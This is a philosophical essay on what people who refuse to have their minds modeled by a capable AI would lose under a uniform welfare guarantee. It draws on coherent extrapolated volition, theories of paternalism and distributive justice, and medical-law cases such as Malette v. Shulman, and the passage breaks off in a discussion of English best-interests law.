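# What people who refuse to be modeled by an AI lose under a general guarantee of wellbeing

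## What does it mean to protect someone without modeling what they want?

Some proposals for very capable AI would have the system decide what to do by working out what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. In the most ambitious versions, the AI builds an individual model of each person, which it uses to predict what that person wants or would want. Some people, called refusers here, will not let the AI model their minds or preferences. The AI could still look after them through a welfare guarantee, a set of protections and goods that it promises to everyone alike, whatever they value. Such a guarantee requires knowledge of human beings in general but not of any particular refuser.

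No existing AI system makes this choice for a whole population, but similar, smaller systems handle single conversations and debates. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate for absent people, who can inspect and correct what the representatives put forward. People whom researchers only simulate usually don't have that option. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, proposes that messaging platforms honor a person's refusal, conversation by conversation, when AI assistants draw on shared archives. Few writers have directly addressed the position of people who refuse to be modeled, so most of the evidence comes from fields such as medical law and economics and applies to AI only by analogy.

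### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honor his decision but fail to get him the diamond he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

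To find a person's volition, the AI starts with a model of their mind. Yudkowsky pictured a model of every individual mind, detailed enough to predict how that mind would change under certain improvements. For a person called Fred, the AI gives the modeled Fred facts he lacks, lets him think longer and more cleverly, and moves him toward the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants Steve dead out of hatred, but believes that hatred is no reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the improved Fred no longer wants to kill Steve. Because people change one another's minds, the AI has to extrapolate them growing up together rather than separately. The ideal is an experiment on the real Fred that would give him the knowledge, have him think for a year, and see what he believes after fifty more years of growing up.

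Extrapolating a person's wishes seldom gives one clear answer, so Yudkowsky proposed rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At the greatest distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

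The AI compares people only after this step. It acts where many extrapolated volitions strongly agree and there is no strong opposition. It weighs how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference among 10 percent of humankind might offset a weak and muddled one among 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives two examples. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the AI stops it. They would probably not agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI leaves toppings alone.

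The pizza example matters to the refuser because it shows that CEV does not promise anyone a life arranged to their taste. CEV uses its model of Fred to find out how his volition weighs in a collective answer, and serving him personally would be a further use of that model. Yudkowsky also allowed that a coarse statistical picture of the population might be enough for emergency help, on which most people predictably agree. A refuser would lose little by staying out of such a modest scheme, but would lose more as the AI did more with what it knew about individuals.

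CEV is still only an idea for a long-term goal, and Arbital treats it as far too hard for a first attempt at building AI smarter than humans. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about how present-day AI could help people flourish, counts CEV as a predecessor but does not assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint.

### Reasons to refuse

One reason to avoid modeling someone is that the model may itself be a person. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, pointed out that an AI trying to predict people accurately has to predict, among other things, why they talk about having experiences. Astronomers predict the planets well by tracking a simplified version of each body from moment to moment. The best predictor of a human being may likewise be a simulation, one so detailed that it is a person, though not necessarily the same person. An AI also considers many hypotheses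 and discards most of them. If the hypotheses are people, discarding them kills them, possibly by the trillion. This is usually called mind crime, meaning wrong done to a conscious simulated mind.

*Sims and Vulnerability* quotes a short argument that such minds are possible: consciousness is a product of the brain, brain cells obey the laws of physics, and a computer can in principle simulate what they do to any level of precision. One reply is that a useful model of a person would be too abstract to be conscious. Yudkowsky answered that this would be convenient, but nobody knows whether it is true. He wanted a test, the "nonperson predicate" of his title, which returns 0 only for things that are definitely not people and may return 1 for anything. An AI could then restrict itself to models that score 0. He had only trivial examples of such a test, and leaving the problem to the AI is awkward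 because it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Someone who refuses to be modeled on these grounds is protecting a person the model might create, and may fear nothing for herself.

Privacy is a simpler reason to refuse being modeled. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Digital Twins* that consent to the use of one's data is not consent to a model of one's mind. Their example is Diego, a patient whose clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use, and tests treatments on the model before trying them on him. Diego may have agreed to the clinical use of his records without knowing that the clinic would simulate his reactions. An insurer might later use the same model to estimate whether he will keep to his treatment. A model that shows which arguments work on Diego when he is tired also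 becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate.

People may also distrust a model because it could be used to discount their objections. Suppose Diego objects to involving his family and the model predicts that their involvement would help. His therapist may then treat the objection as a symptom, when it might be a reason to correct the model. A person who expects this has reason to prevent the model from existing at all. Bonagiri and colleagues propose a "refusal floor" under which people could decline such systems without losing work, education, care or public services. This is similar to the welfare guarantee but more modest, since it protects access to ordinary institutions without addressing how well they suit the person. They also warn that institutions may build models of people without their knowledge, sometimes from data on similar people. On their account, an average becomes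 a model of Diego once a clinic applies it as if it revealed his own mind. By that test, a guarantee that is the same for everyone respects his refusal, but one that the AI quietly adjusts for "patients like Diego" probably does not.

There may also be some kinds of copying that nobody can validly consent to. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), on AI duplicates of Holocaust witnesses, raises the possibility that consenting to being duplicated is like consenting to slavery.

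In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested that people might object on religious grounds to being predicted by a machine without an immortal soul. He expected CEV to detect this and shut itself down harmlessly. But it would shut down only if humankind's volition as a whole opposed prediction, so it would not help a religious objector if most people accepted being predicted. And the AI would discover the objection only after it had learned to predict the people who object.

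### Welfare and values

One can care about someone without giving weight to what they value. Arbital points out that humans could be right to care about the welfare of other mammals and still regret counting the mammals' extrapolated volitions, which might turn out very strange. Among people, too, declining to extrapolate someone's volition is different from not caring what happens to them. But Arbital warns that the builders of an AI could use this distinction to justify extrapolating only their own volitions.

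Philosophers had long drawn this distinction for other purposes. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, distinguishes a person's welfare, meaning what benefits her, from what she values, even rationally. When we care for someone, we want her welfare for its own sake. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, similarly treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. A nurse who stays in a besieged city acts on her values at the expense of her well-being, whereas someone who cared only about her welfare would get her out.

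Still, Darwall grants that helping someone realize her values is almost always a significant part of advancing her welfare. If he is right, a guarantee of wellbeing that ignores values will fall short by the standard of wellbeing as well as by the refuser's own.

A small-scale version of this distinction already exists. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, separates "principals," whose instructions carry weight with Claude, from people whose interests Claude should merely take into account. When Claude negotiates for a client, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Someone who refuses to be modeled would be in roughly the same position as the other side. The analogy is imperfect, since a party to a negotiation can usually walk away.

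Someone who refuses to be modeled may be denied a fitted life, a say in their own treatment, and a say about the world. In a fitted life, food, medicine, housing and company suit that particular person rather than an average one. People have a say in their treatment when their own values determine what others may do to them. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, similarly defines personal autonomy as determining one's conduct by one's most cherished values. People have a say about the world when their preferences have some influence on what happens beyond their own lives. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, considerate jailers could study a prisoner's sleep and digestion until his days suited him in every detail, without giving him any say in his treatment or about the world.

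Some of this protection needs no model. A person who refuses to be modeled can leave instructions, which the AI can follow without predicting anything about that person. Instructions work best for preferences about the person's own life, and even then only for situations the person foresaw. Preferences about the wider world are harder to accommodate this way, because other people live in the same world and have their own instructions. A reader's comment on the Arbital page notes that growing wealth could let everyone live a happy, normal life, but that preferences about the world at large compete with one another because satisfying any of them takes resources.

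### A guarantee written in advance

Programmers could write a welfare guarantee into the AI before switching it on. Alternatively the AI could arrive at one later, because humankind's extrapolated volition asks for it. Yudkowsky had a distinction for this. An "initial dynamic" is the process with which the AI begins, and its purpose is to ask what solution people want. A "Nice Place to Live" is a solution, a world that people might enjoy inhabiting. He thought CEV could serve as such a place with some additions, for instance a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, in place of an AI that optimized every detail of their lives. But he gave seven reasons for keeping additions like these out of the initial dynamic:

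- They are complex, which makes the system harder to build.
- They are guesses, and each guess is another chance of error.
- They are only means to an end.
- They matter only if humanity wants to live inside its own volition and not somewhere else.
- A decent initial dynamic would have to be able to work them out anyway.
- Once they are part of the structure, they are harder to take out than they would have been to add later.
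- They are too much fun to speculate about.

When a correspondent asked Yudkowsky what would stop an extrapolated majority from mistreating a minority, he guessed that the eventual successor to CEV would contain a bill of rights. He would not write one himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

For most people this is a reasonable case for waiting. But someone who refuses to be modeled will have no weight in the later decision, so they gain most from a protection that it cannot easily undo. For them, the difficulty of removing a rule counts in its favor. A guarantee that arrives later will depend on how much the people in the extrapolation base (those whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts) care about everyone outside it.

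Yudkowsky's argument against lists of principles is harder for the refuser to answer. He loosely treats human motivation as a function U(x), the sum of components U₁(x) through U₂₄₅(x). If programmers gave an AI rough versions of only the first ten as its goal, it would completely disregard U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. He mentioned the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but disregard liberty. A welfare guarantee is less dangerous because it would set a minimum beneath the AI's other aims rather than be its only goal. But a refuser may get little beyond that minimum. If few other people share the refuser's U₁₁, the system has no other source of information about it.

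*Position* (2026) proposes holding AI to a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override. It compares these to John Rawls's "primary goods," things useful to people whatever their aims. A welfare guarantee would govern what people receive rather than how an AI behaves, and it is much less clear that everyone would find the same things useful to receive.

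### Ruth, Amir and Ines

Consider a plain guarantee of health, safety, company and comfort, and three imagined refusers who live under it.

Ruth's faith forbids blood transfusion, and she refuses to be modeled because she believes no machine should look into a soul. After a road accident, she is unconscious and losing blood. She needs a transfusion for her health and safety, so she gets one. She wakes in good condition, but she would rather have died than receive it. The guarantee suits her well in most other respects, but she had no say in her own treatment. A signed card in her purse could have given her that say, provided that stated wishes override the guarantee.

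Amir is autistic, and ordinary company and noise are painful to him. People have been explaining him to himself since he was a child, and he does not want a machine to do it with more authority. The guarantee gives him what most people would like: neighbors close by, shared meals, and a visitor when he has been alone for several days. Silence might make him more comfortable, but the guarantee also bases its standard of comfort on most people. He can ask for fewer visitors, but for his life to suit him as well as his neighbors' lives suit them, he would have to keep asking, about the lighting, the hum of the ventilation, and anything else nobody thought to check.

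Ines is healthy and sociable and has no complaint about what she receives. She refused to be modeled because she feared that a detailed model of her would be a conscious being, which the AI would create and then delete. She also wants most of space left untouched, whereas Yudkowsky, writing in 2004, looked forward to a future in which stars and galaxies become our cities. A promise of health, safety, company and comfort does not address that disagreement. Stating her wish does not help much either, because no way of treating her would satisfy it. Under CEV her volition would at least have counted for something, but it might still have lost, because Yudkowsky's rules required little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures, and Ines wants to rule out a very wide one.

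## Can a guarantee of wellbeing be neutral between ways of life?

To protect Ruth, Amir and Ines equally, whoever writes a welfare guarantee must decide which needs matter most, and they cannot use each person's own ranking without finding out what it is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought that people already treat strangers in much this way. *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon 1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The monument matters more to him than food, but his claim on strangers for help with it is weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. Scanlon allowed that the man might have some claim to help with the monument.

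Any moral theory that compares what different people gain and lose needs a standard for doing so. Scanlon called such a standard subjective if it relies solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. If a man wants stone more than bread, his claim to stone is stronger by a subjective standard, but the bread can still be more urgent by an objective one.

Extrapolated volition is a subjective standard in this sense, because the AI starts only from a person's preferences, even though it corrects them. A guarantee that is the same for everyone needs an objective standard. Someone who refuses to be modeled and relies on the guarantee is therefore asking the AI to treat her by an objective standard, as Scanlon thought strangers usually treat each other.

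### Why food comes before monuments

Scanlon's main argument for the objective standard was that subjective standards give answers about urgency that most people find plainly wrong. He also tried to explain why people have weak claims to help with their special interests. He thought the reason was that such an interest might never have arisen, which makes it peripheral from an objective point of view, however much it means to the person who has it. He did not think the reason was that people choose these interests, because a passion for some activity may begin with a decision or grow almost unnoticed out of chance encounters, and he thought the person's claim on others was equally strong in both cases.

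Religion fits this account badly. Many people have no religion, yet most of us think it especially serious to interfere with someone's worship. Scanlon suggested that we think so only because "religion or something like it" is central to everyone's life. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, asked how the "something like it" must resemble religion. If it only has to matter as much to the person, the standard is subjective again. If it has to resemble religion in some other respect, Cohen could not see what in every normal person's life would qualify.

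This matters for a guarantee because whoever writes it has to list the categories. The list would probably include freedom of worship. But a woman who has spent forty years mapping the fields of a drowned village, and who would give up most comforts to finish, would have to hope that someone counted her map as "something like" a religion.

Scanlon himself described the reasons for using an objective standard as inconclusive and possibly circular. Philosophers want a measure of urgency to work out what people owe each other. The reasoning could become circular because the most natural explanation of why food is more urgent than monuments may be that people owe each other food but not monuments.

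One could also doubt that objective wellbeing exists. In *Well-Being and Objectivity*, Wisniewski asks whether any element of wellbeing is completely independent of everyone's desires, interests and preferences. A guarantee might not need such an element, because it could use a list of what nearly everybody wants and apply it even to people who want something else. That would protect most people, but it would give the exceptions no reason to accept the list as an account of their own good.

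In a later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), Scanlon accepted that measures of this kind have moral ideas built into them. Rawls's primary goods and Sen's "capabilities," meaning what a person is able to do and be, cover only what Rawls and Sen think society is responsible for providing. Two people could score the same on either measure even if one had a much happier and more successful life. Scanlon did not consider this a defect, because the measures were never meant to capture everything that makes a life go well. But it means that people who write a guarantee cannot present their list as a neutral finding about human welfare, because the list depends on their view of what people owe each other, and a refuser may disagree with that view.

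Promising "wellbeing" without specifying its contents does not avoid the decision about what to guarantee. According to Scanlon, success in one's main aims is part of wellbeing, so a person's wellbeing is largely undefined until her aims are known. A general rule could tell the AI to promote the wellbeing of each person it deals with, which would require it to learn her aims. Or the rule could name particular opportunities and kinds of help that everyone has reason to want, which would not require that knowledge. An AI with individual models could follow either rule. For people who refuse to be modeled, it could follow only the second, unless they had told it their aims themselves.

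### Forcing, listing and funding

Paternalism means replacing a person's judgment of what is good for her with one's own, for her benefit. Some philosophers use the word only for interference with her choices. In the wider sense, a guarantee can be paternalist in at least three ways.

The AI may force a good on someone, as it does when it gives Ruth blood. The people who choose the list of goods may also be paternalist, even if nobody has to accept anything on it. Amir's guarantee includes company because the people who wrote it thought company was good for people, and it leaves out silence because they did not think of silence. Finally, the AI may fund some projects and not others, such as a clinic but not a monument.

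Refusing to pay for the man's monument is paternalist if the AI refuses because it thinks he would be better off eating, since it is then overruling him about his own life. The AI could instead refuse because other people have no duty to provide monuments. He would still go without his monument, but the AI need not have any opinion about what is good for him. Scanlon's 1975 argument was about what strangers owe, so it does not have to be paternalist.

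Much also depends on whether the AI provides goods or money. If it provides meals, the man who wants to build a monument can refuse to eat them, but he still won't have any stone. If it provides money, he can buy stone and go hungry, and the AI then has to decide whether to feed him again. Feeding him would indirectly pay for the monument, but refusing would let him starve under a guarantee of wellbeing. Whoever writes the guarantee would have to choose between these policies, since both treat everyone alike.

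Scanlon describes someone who has good reason to become an artist or a labor organizer even though her life will go less well for her as a result. If she needs help, he thinks her friends or family may have reason to give it. People in general owe her less. They should not harm her, and they should relieve her pain and distress when this takes no great sacrifice. By analogy, an AI with an individual model of Ruth might help her as a friend would, even when this reduces her welfare, while an AI that knows only the guarantee can do no more than a conscientious stranger would. The analogy is loose, because friends learn about each other through a shared life, and Ruth objects to being known through an AI's model.

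### Offering a good without requiring anyone to use it

The best-known answer to the charge of paternalism comes from the capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. In 1979 Sen asked what egalitarians should try to make equal. His answer, as Robeyns recounts in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, was "basic capabilities," partly because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. That reason concerns Amir more than Ruth. But the approach also distinguishes what people are able to do from what they do.

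Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten. A government that guaranteed nourishment would have to feed both, while one that guaranteed the opportunity to be well nourished would have to feed the starving person and make food available to the other. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities and argued that, for adults, governments should generally aim to provide the capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them.

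This removes most of the forcing, since Amir can skip the shared meals and the monument builder can fast. It does less to make the list itself neutral. Séverine Deneulin's *Perfectionism, Paternalism and Liberalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (2002) argues that the approach depends on a view of what a good human life contains and becomes paternalist to some degree once governments act on it. Even an unwanted opportunity can do harm, because every item on the list takes resources and attention that could have gone to something else, and the person who wanted that other thing had no part in choosing the list.

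*Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (Ian Carter, 2014) identifies the problem more exactly. If a capability is valuable because what it enables people to do is valuable, then someone has already judged which ways of living are worth making possible. Carter argued that the approach could eliminate all paternalism only by valuing freedom in itself, whatever it is freedom to do. The monument builder would welcome that, but it would give little guidance to people drafting a guarantee, who still have to decide whether to build hospitals or quarries.

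Rutger Claassen's *Capability Paternalism* (2014) seems to raise the more serious difficulty for Ruth. Nussbaum accepted exceptions in which governments should promote the actual use of a good. Children, for example, have to be educated and not just offered an education. Claassen sorted these exceptions into five categories and argued that some of them could expand until they were no longer exceptional. This might happen with health. Someone who fasts for too long loses the ability to do anything else, so a government that cares about her future opportunities has a reason to stop her. The same is true to some extent of every lasting commitment, including a vow of poverty or a decision to have six children. A very capable AI would be better than any government at predicting which choices will close off others, so it would find more reasons to intervene.

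Some goods cannot be offered to people one at a time. If an AI eradicates malaria, nobody can choose to keep living with the risk of it. Sen counted the elimination of epidemics as a gain in freedom, because people get the life they would have chosen even though they did not control the decision. That is surely right for almost everyone. But a man who believes that God sends illness as a trial would lose the trial of malaria, and he could not refuse eradication as he could refuse a pill.

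How the AI provides a good can therefore matter as much as what the good is. Yudkowsky gave aging as an example of a background rule he would like changed. People who think they ought to grow old can refuse a treatment for aging, but they cannot refuse a change to the conditions of life that stops everyone from aging. A guarantee could require the AI to prefer treatments that people can refuse wherever it has a choice, though it may not have one with infectious diseases. Yudkowsky had once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. By 2004 he was no longer sure, partly because he thought that ruling out such effects would also remove so much of human nature.

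### Are religious commitments expensive tastes?

Opportunities cost money, and some ways of life cost more than others. Rawls compared a person satisfied with milk, bread and beans to another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. To make the two equally satisfied, a society would have to give the second a higher income. Most people find this unfair, and Rawls took it as a reason to share out primary goods instead of satisfaction. The question for a guarantee is whether the monument builder is in the same position as the lover of wine.

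The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that society should make people's resources equal and let them pay for their own tastes and convictions. He counted physical and mental powers among a person's circumstances, so a disability could justify extra resources. He counted beliefs about what makes a life successful as part of the person, so someone whose beliefs are expensive to live by gets nothing extra. On this view, the monument builder gets the same share as everyone else and can spend it on the monument.

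Cohen argued, against Dworkin, that the relevant distinction is between people who are badly off through choice and those who are badly off through bad luck, and that people do not choose all of their convictions. Most people acquire their religion, like their language, from their upbringing. Cohen saw nothing strange in a poor or lame believer asking for the cost of transport to a pilgrimage that her religion requires. He also thought that a believer whose worship happens to be expensive could reasonably ask for a public subsidy, because everyone should be equally able to worship.

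Scanlon objected to this view with the example of a religion that makes its followers feel guilty. It would be odd to compensate them for the guilt, since they believe they ought to feel it. In response, Cohen revised his principle so that society should compensate people for a disadvantage if they did not choose it and would choose to be without it. The believer would not choose to be without her guilt. Someone who loves Alban Berg's music would gladly be rid of the expense, however, because it has nothing to do with why the music is good. The monument builder would usually be glad to be rid of the expense too, but if his god demands the monument because it is expensive, he has no claim to a subsidy.

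Cohen's principle seems more generous to unusual religions than Dworkin's, but an AI that applied it would have to know a good deal about a person's mind, including how she came by her commitments and which of their burdens she would give up. If she told the AI this herself, and costly commitments brought larger payments, she would have a reason to exaggerate and the AI would have a reason to check. Cohen knew of a similar objection to making people equally satisfied, and joked about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who asks people whether they are unusually happy today. He thought the intrusion was a practical reason to equalize resources instead, but he did not count it against the ideal itself. Someone who refuses to be modeled mainly wants to avoid that intrusion, so she may do better with Dworkin's rule, which is stricter about paying for her religion but does not require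 anyone to examine it.

Dworkin later defended his position in *Sovereign Virtue*. Matthew Clayton remarked in a review of the book that Cohen's critique had gone largely unanswered until then. Dworkin replied that people do not see their own convictions as bad luck for which others should compensate them. This is plausible for Ruth, who would be offended if someone pitied her for her faith. It is less persuasive about the burdens of living by a conviction, which she could regret without regretting the conviction itself.

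People with unusual commitments often want an exemption from a rule rather than a subsidy. Jonathan Quong (2006), in *Cultural Exemptions, Expensive Tastes, and Equal Opportunities*, defended some exemptions as a way to let people combine their religion with ordinary opportunities such as a job. McGann (2012), in *Equal treatment and exemptions*, makes a related case. Suppose there is $100 to share, and Smith wants something that costs $60 while Jones wants something that costs $40. If each gets the price of what he wants, Smith can still switch to Jones's choice, but Jones can't afford Smith's. The subsidy therefore reduces Jones's freedom. But when a building site lets a Sikh wear his turban instead of a hard hat, he gets access to the same job as everyone else and nobody's share shrinks.

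Critics of exemptions reply that a fair law applies to everybody. Members of the Hell's Angels motorcycle club also hate crash helmets, and they have to wear them. McGann answers that people cannot give up a burdensome belief the way they might switch to a cheaper wine, and that acting against one's convictions damages self-respect in a way that going without wine does not. But on his account, believers can claim special treatment only to secure an opportunity that justice already guarantees to everyone. He does not think the opportunity to eat meat is one of these, so Jews and Muslims who cannot get kosher or halal meat have no claim to special treatment on that ground.

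The legal philosopher Brian Leiter sees no good reason to exempt religious objectors and not secular ones, and he would allow an exemption only if it does not shift burdens or risks onto others. In *Religion and Insularity*, Eberle (2014) rejects Leiter's claim that religions typically shield their commands from scrutiny and defends exemptions more broadly, but he too would not reserve them for religion. Leiter's rule would suit a guarantee for people who refuse to be modeled, because the AI would only have to work out what burdens or risks an exemption would put on other people. It would not have to decide whether a belief was religious or how deeply someone held it. Ruth's refusal of blood burdens others very little, but the monument would not qualify because someone has to provide the stone.

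### Mistakes in a fixed list

Yudkowsky warns that fixed lists leave things out and that some of their items will be wrong. If a guarantee omits a good, refusers lose something they might have had. If it includes a mistaken item, the AI may impose it. A right to lifesaving treatment without a right to decline it would be a mistake of this kind.

Yudkowsky also complained that people who propose such lists never include a way out in case they are mistaken. He compared the United States in 1800 and in 2000. Even many abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have forbidden it forever if they could. People writing a guarantee today presumably have similar blind spots. This is a good argument for letting someone revise the list, but it doesn't establish who should, and refusers may not trust a revision that depends on the modeled wishes of everyone else.

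Christian Rovner, the correspondent who had worried about an extrapolated majority, made Yudkowsky a narrower proposal. When Yudkowsky asked whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky declined to build even this into the system. He argued that a process that started from everybody's volition could later hand control to individuals, but one that started with individual control could never make the opposite change. He also worried that a baby's own volition might not include growing up into a human being, and that an AI that deferred to it completely might turn the baby into something else.

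These reasons count against giving everyone complete control over their own future, but they seem weaker against giving competent adults a right to decline what the AI offers them. Such a right requires no theory of what is good for people, and a person can use it without explaining herself. It can still do harm, for instance when someone panics and declines help she would have been grateful for a week later. But when an AI wrongly respects a refusal, the person is left with the result of her own decision, which is usually easier to justify to her than the result of someone else's.

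### How extrapolation could override a believer

An individual model would not necessarily be more neutral. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who does not hate anyone. The AI predicts that Fred will discover that celestial beings are a myth but will still want to be free of hatred, so it keeps his moral ambition and drops the religion he learned it from. Fred might be content with that, but Ruth probably would not be, because her refusal of blood depends on her belief that God forbids it. If the AI thinks this belief is false and works out what she would want if she knew more, it may conclude that she would want the transfusion.

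Ruth might reasonably resent an AI that follows her extrapolated volition more than one that follows the guarantee. The guarantee takes no account of her faith, but an AI that follows her extrapolated volition would conclude that her faith was a mistake and give her a blood transfusion on the grounds that she would really want it.

In a deliberately extreme example, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to distrust their own judgment. They might agree to extrapolate everyone's volition because they expect that humanity, if it knew more, would see the truth of Islam. He would not want them to check the result in advance and discover that "we'll all end up as atheists," since they might then interfere. Believers and unbelievers can accept the same procedure as long as each side expects to be proved right, but a side that doubts this has a reason to refuse to take part.

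The proposal has some safeguards. The AI should extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, so Ruth could wish for her faith to be left as it is. Yudkowsky also thought that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." But Yudkowsky said that different precautions apply to AI. The AI would also have to model Ruth before it could know what she wished about being modeled.

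Knowing more may well not destroy Ruth's faith, also because faith doesn't depend only on facts. Some people keep their religion through a lifetime of study, and others leave it without learning anything new. Ruth may refuse blood partly out of loyalty to her congregation, and no discovery about the universe would show that to be a mistake. Knowledge is a greater threat to commitments that rest on a particular factual claim than to those that rest on love or a promise.

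### What would happen to Ruth

Under a guarantee of health itself, Ruth gets the transfusion whether or not she carries a card refusing it. Under a guarantee of opportunity, the AI has to make blood available and she may decline it. She is unconscious, so she can decline only through a signed card. If she isn't carrying one, the AI needs a default, and a default that suits most people will be to treat her. Doctors and courts have long had to choose such defaults. Even if she has the card, an AI that tries to protect her opportunities over her whole life could still treat her, on the grounds that she will have none if she dies. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to give her refusal priority over the opportunities she would lose.

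Suppose next that surgeons could save Ruth without blood, by a slower and more expensive method. Under Dworkin's rule, she would probably have to pay the difference out of her own share. Cohen would let the public pay, because the expense is not part of what her religion requires. McGann's argument could also support her claim if emergency care is among the goods to which everyone is entitled, because she should not have to give up her faith to receive it. But his argument is about exemptions and would have to be extended to cover spending. If AI has made medicine very cheap, the disagreement may hardly matter to Ruth.

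Ruth would be even better off if the AI had made the roads so safe that the accident never happened. The AI would be imposing safe roads on everyone without asking, but Ruth has no objection to them. An AI that prevents emergencies will less often have to choose between a person's health and her religion.

If the accident does happen, a right to decline and a signed card protect Ruth better than any of the alternatives, including extrapolating her volition. But they protect her only in situations the card covers. She may have signed it years before anyone invented the synthetic blood that is now in the ambulance. Her church might permit synthetic blood, or she might have made up her own mind about it, but the card records only that she refuses "blood," which leaves it unclear whether she would accept the synthetic kind.

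## How have doctors and courts chosen between general best interests and a person's own values?

Hospitals often face decisions like the one about Ruth. When an important treatment decision has to be made, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make it themselves, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Doctors and judges have argued for decades about how others should decide for these patients. This experience applies to a welfare guarantee only by analogy, but it shows what happened to real patients under different rules.

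Someone deciding for a patient can choose what would be good for the patient, judged from outside (the best-interests standard), or what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits substituted judgment into the factual question of what this patient would decide now if she were able to, and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A welfare guarantee resembles the best-interests standard in its most general form. Extrapolated volition resembles substituted judgment but is more ambitious, because the AI improves the modeled person before finding out what she wants.

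Medical ethicists usually apply these standards in a fixed order, which Funer and Hempeler set out. Doctors and relatives first look for wishes the patient expressed about treatment, either in conversation or in an advance directive, which gives written instructions for when she cannot decide. If they find none, they try to infer what she would want, based on her values and past choices. They turn to best interests only if they know nothing about her values or if, like a baby, she has never been able to decide.

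Someone who refuses to be modeled is in effect telling the AI to skip the middle step of inferring what she would want. The AI can follow whatever instructions she has given, but on everything else it has to rely on what is good for people in general. How much she loses therefore depends largely on how often her instructions don't cover a decision.

### A card in a purse

On June 30, 1979, Georgette Malette, 57, arrived unconscious and bleeding heavily at a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse stating in French that she was a Jehovah's Witness, that she wanted no blood or blood products under any circumstances, and that she fully understood what this implied. The card had no date or witness's signature. David Shulman, the family doctor on emergency duty, knew what it said but gave her blood when her blood pressure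 fell sharply. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and told him to stop, but he refused.

Malette recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Doctors may treat an unconscious person in an emergency because the law assumes that she, as a reasonable person, would want help. Malette's card made that assumption impossible. A doctor who knows that a patient has refused a treatment may not override her decision, even if he and most other people think it is foolish.

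Shulman's doubts about the card were plausible. Malette might have left her faith since signing it, or signed it under pressure from her family. She might not have understood the risk, or might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. To settle these doubts, Shulman would have needed something like an individual model of her, which the court did not require. He had to accept the card because he had no evidence against it, and the judges thought that her carrying it could itself confirm that she still meant it. If he had had evidence that it did not express her real wishes, he could have treated her like any other patient.

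The court thus protected Malette's values without relying on substituted judgment, which would have required someone to predict what she would want. It declined to consider whether her daughter could have refused blood for her if there had been no card. This is a third option besides judging a person's interests from outside and reconstructing her choice, and it seems the most promising for people who refuse to be modeled.

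Following such a card is risky because it may be out of date, and the Ontario Court of Appeal placed that risk on the person who carries it. If she dies because her card was out of date, neither she nor her dependents can complain that it misrepresented her. People do change their minds about treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad. But Hannah was awake and could tell her doctors that she had changed her mind.

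The ruling was also easier because the card was clear. It ruled out one procedure that ordinary people understand, and it plainly covered the emergency that occurred. It also said that Malette had no objection to "nonblood alternatives" and named several, including saline. A similar sentence on Ruth's card would have helped with the synthetic blood in the ambulance, though perhaps not if it had been made from donated blood.

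### From medical opinion to the patient's point of view

Most patients carry no such card. *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) explains that English law used to leave decisions about their treatment largely to doctors. In *Re F*, a case about sterilizing a woman with learning disabilities, the House of Lords held that doctors could lawfully treat a patient who could not consent if the treatment was in her best interests. The test was whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the treatment. Series found it striking how little the judges referred to the woman's own perspective.

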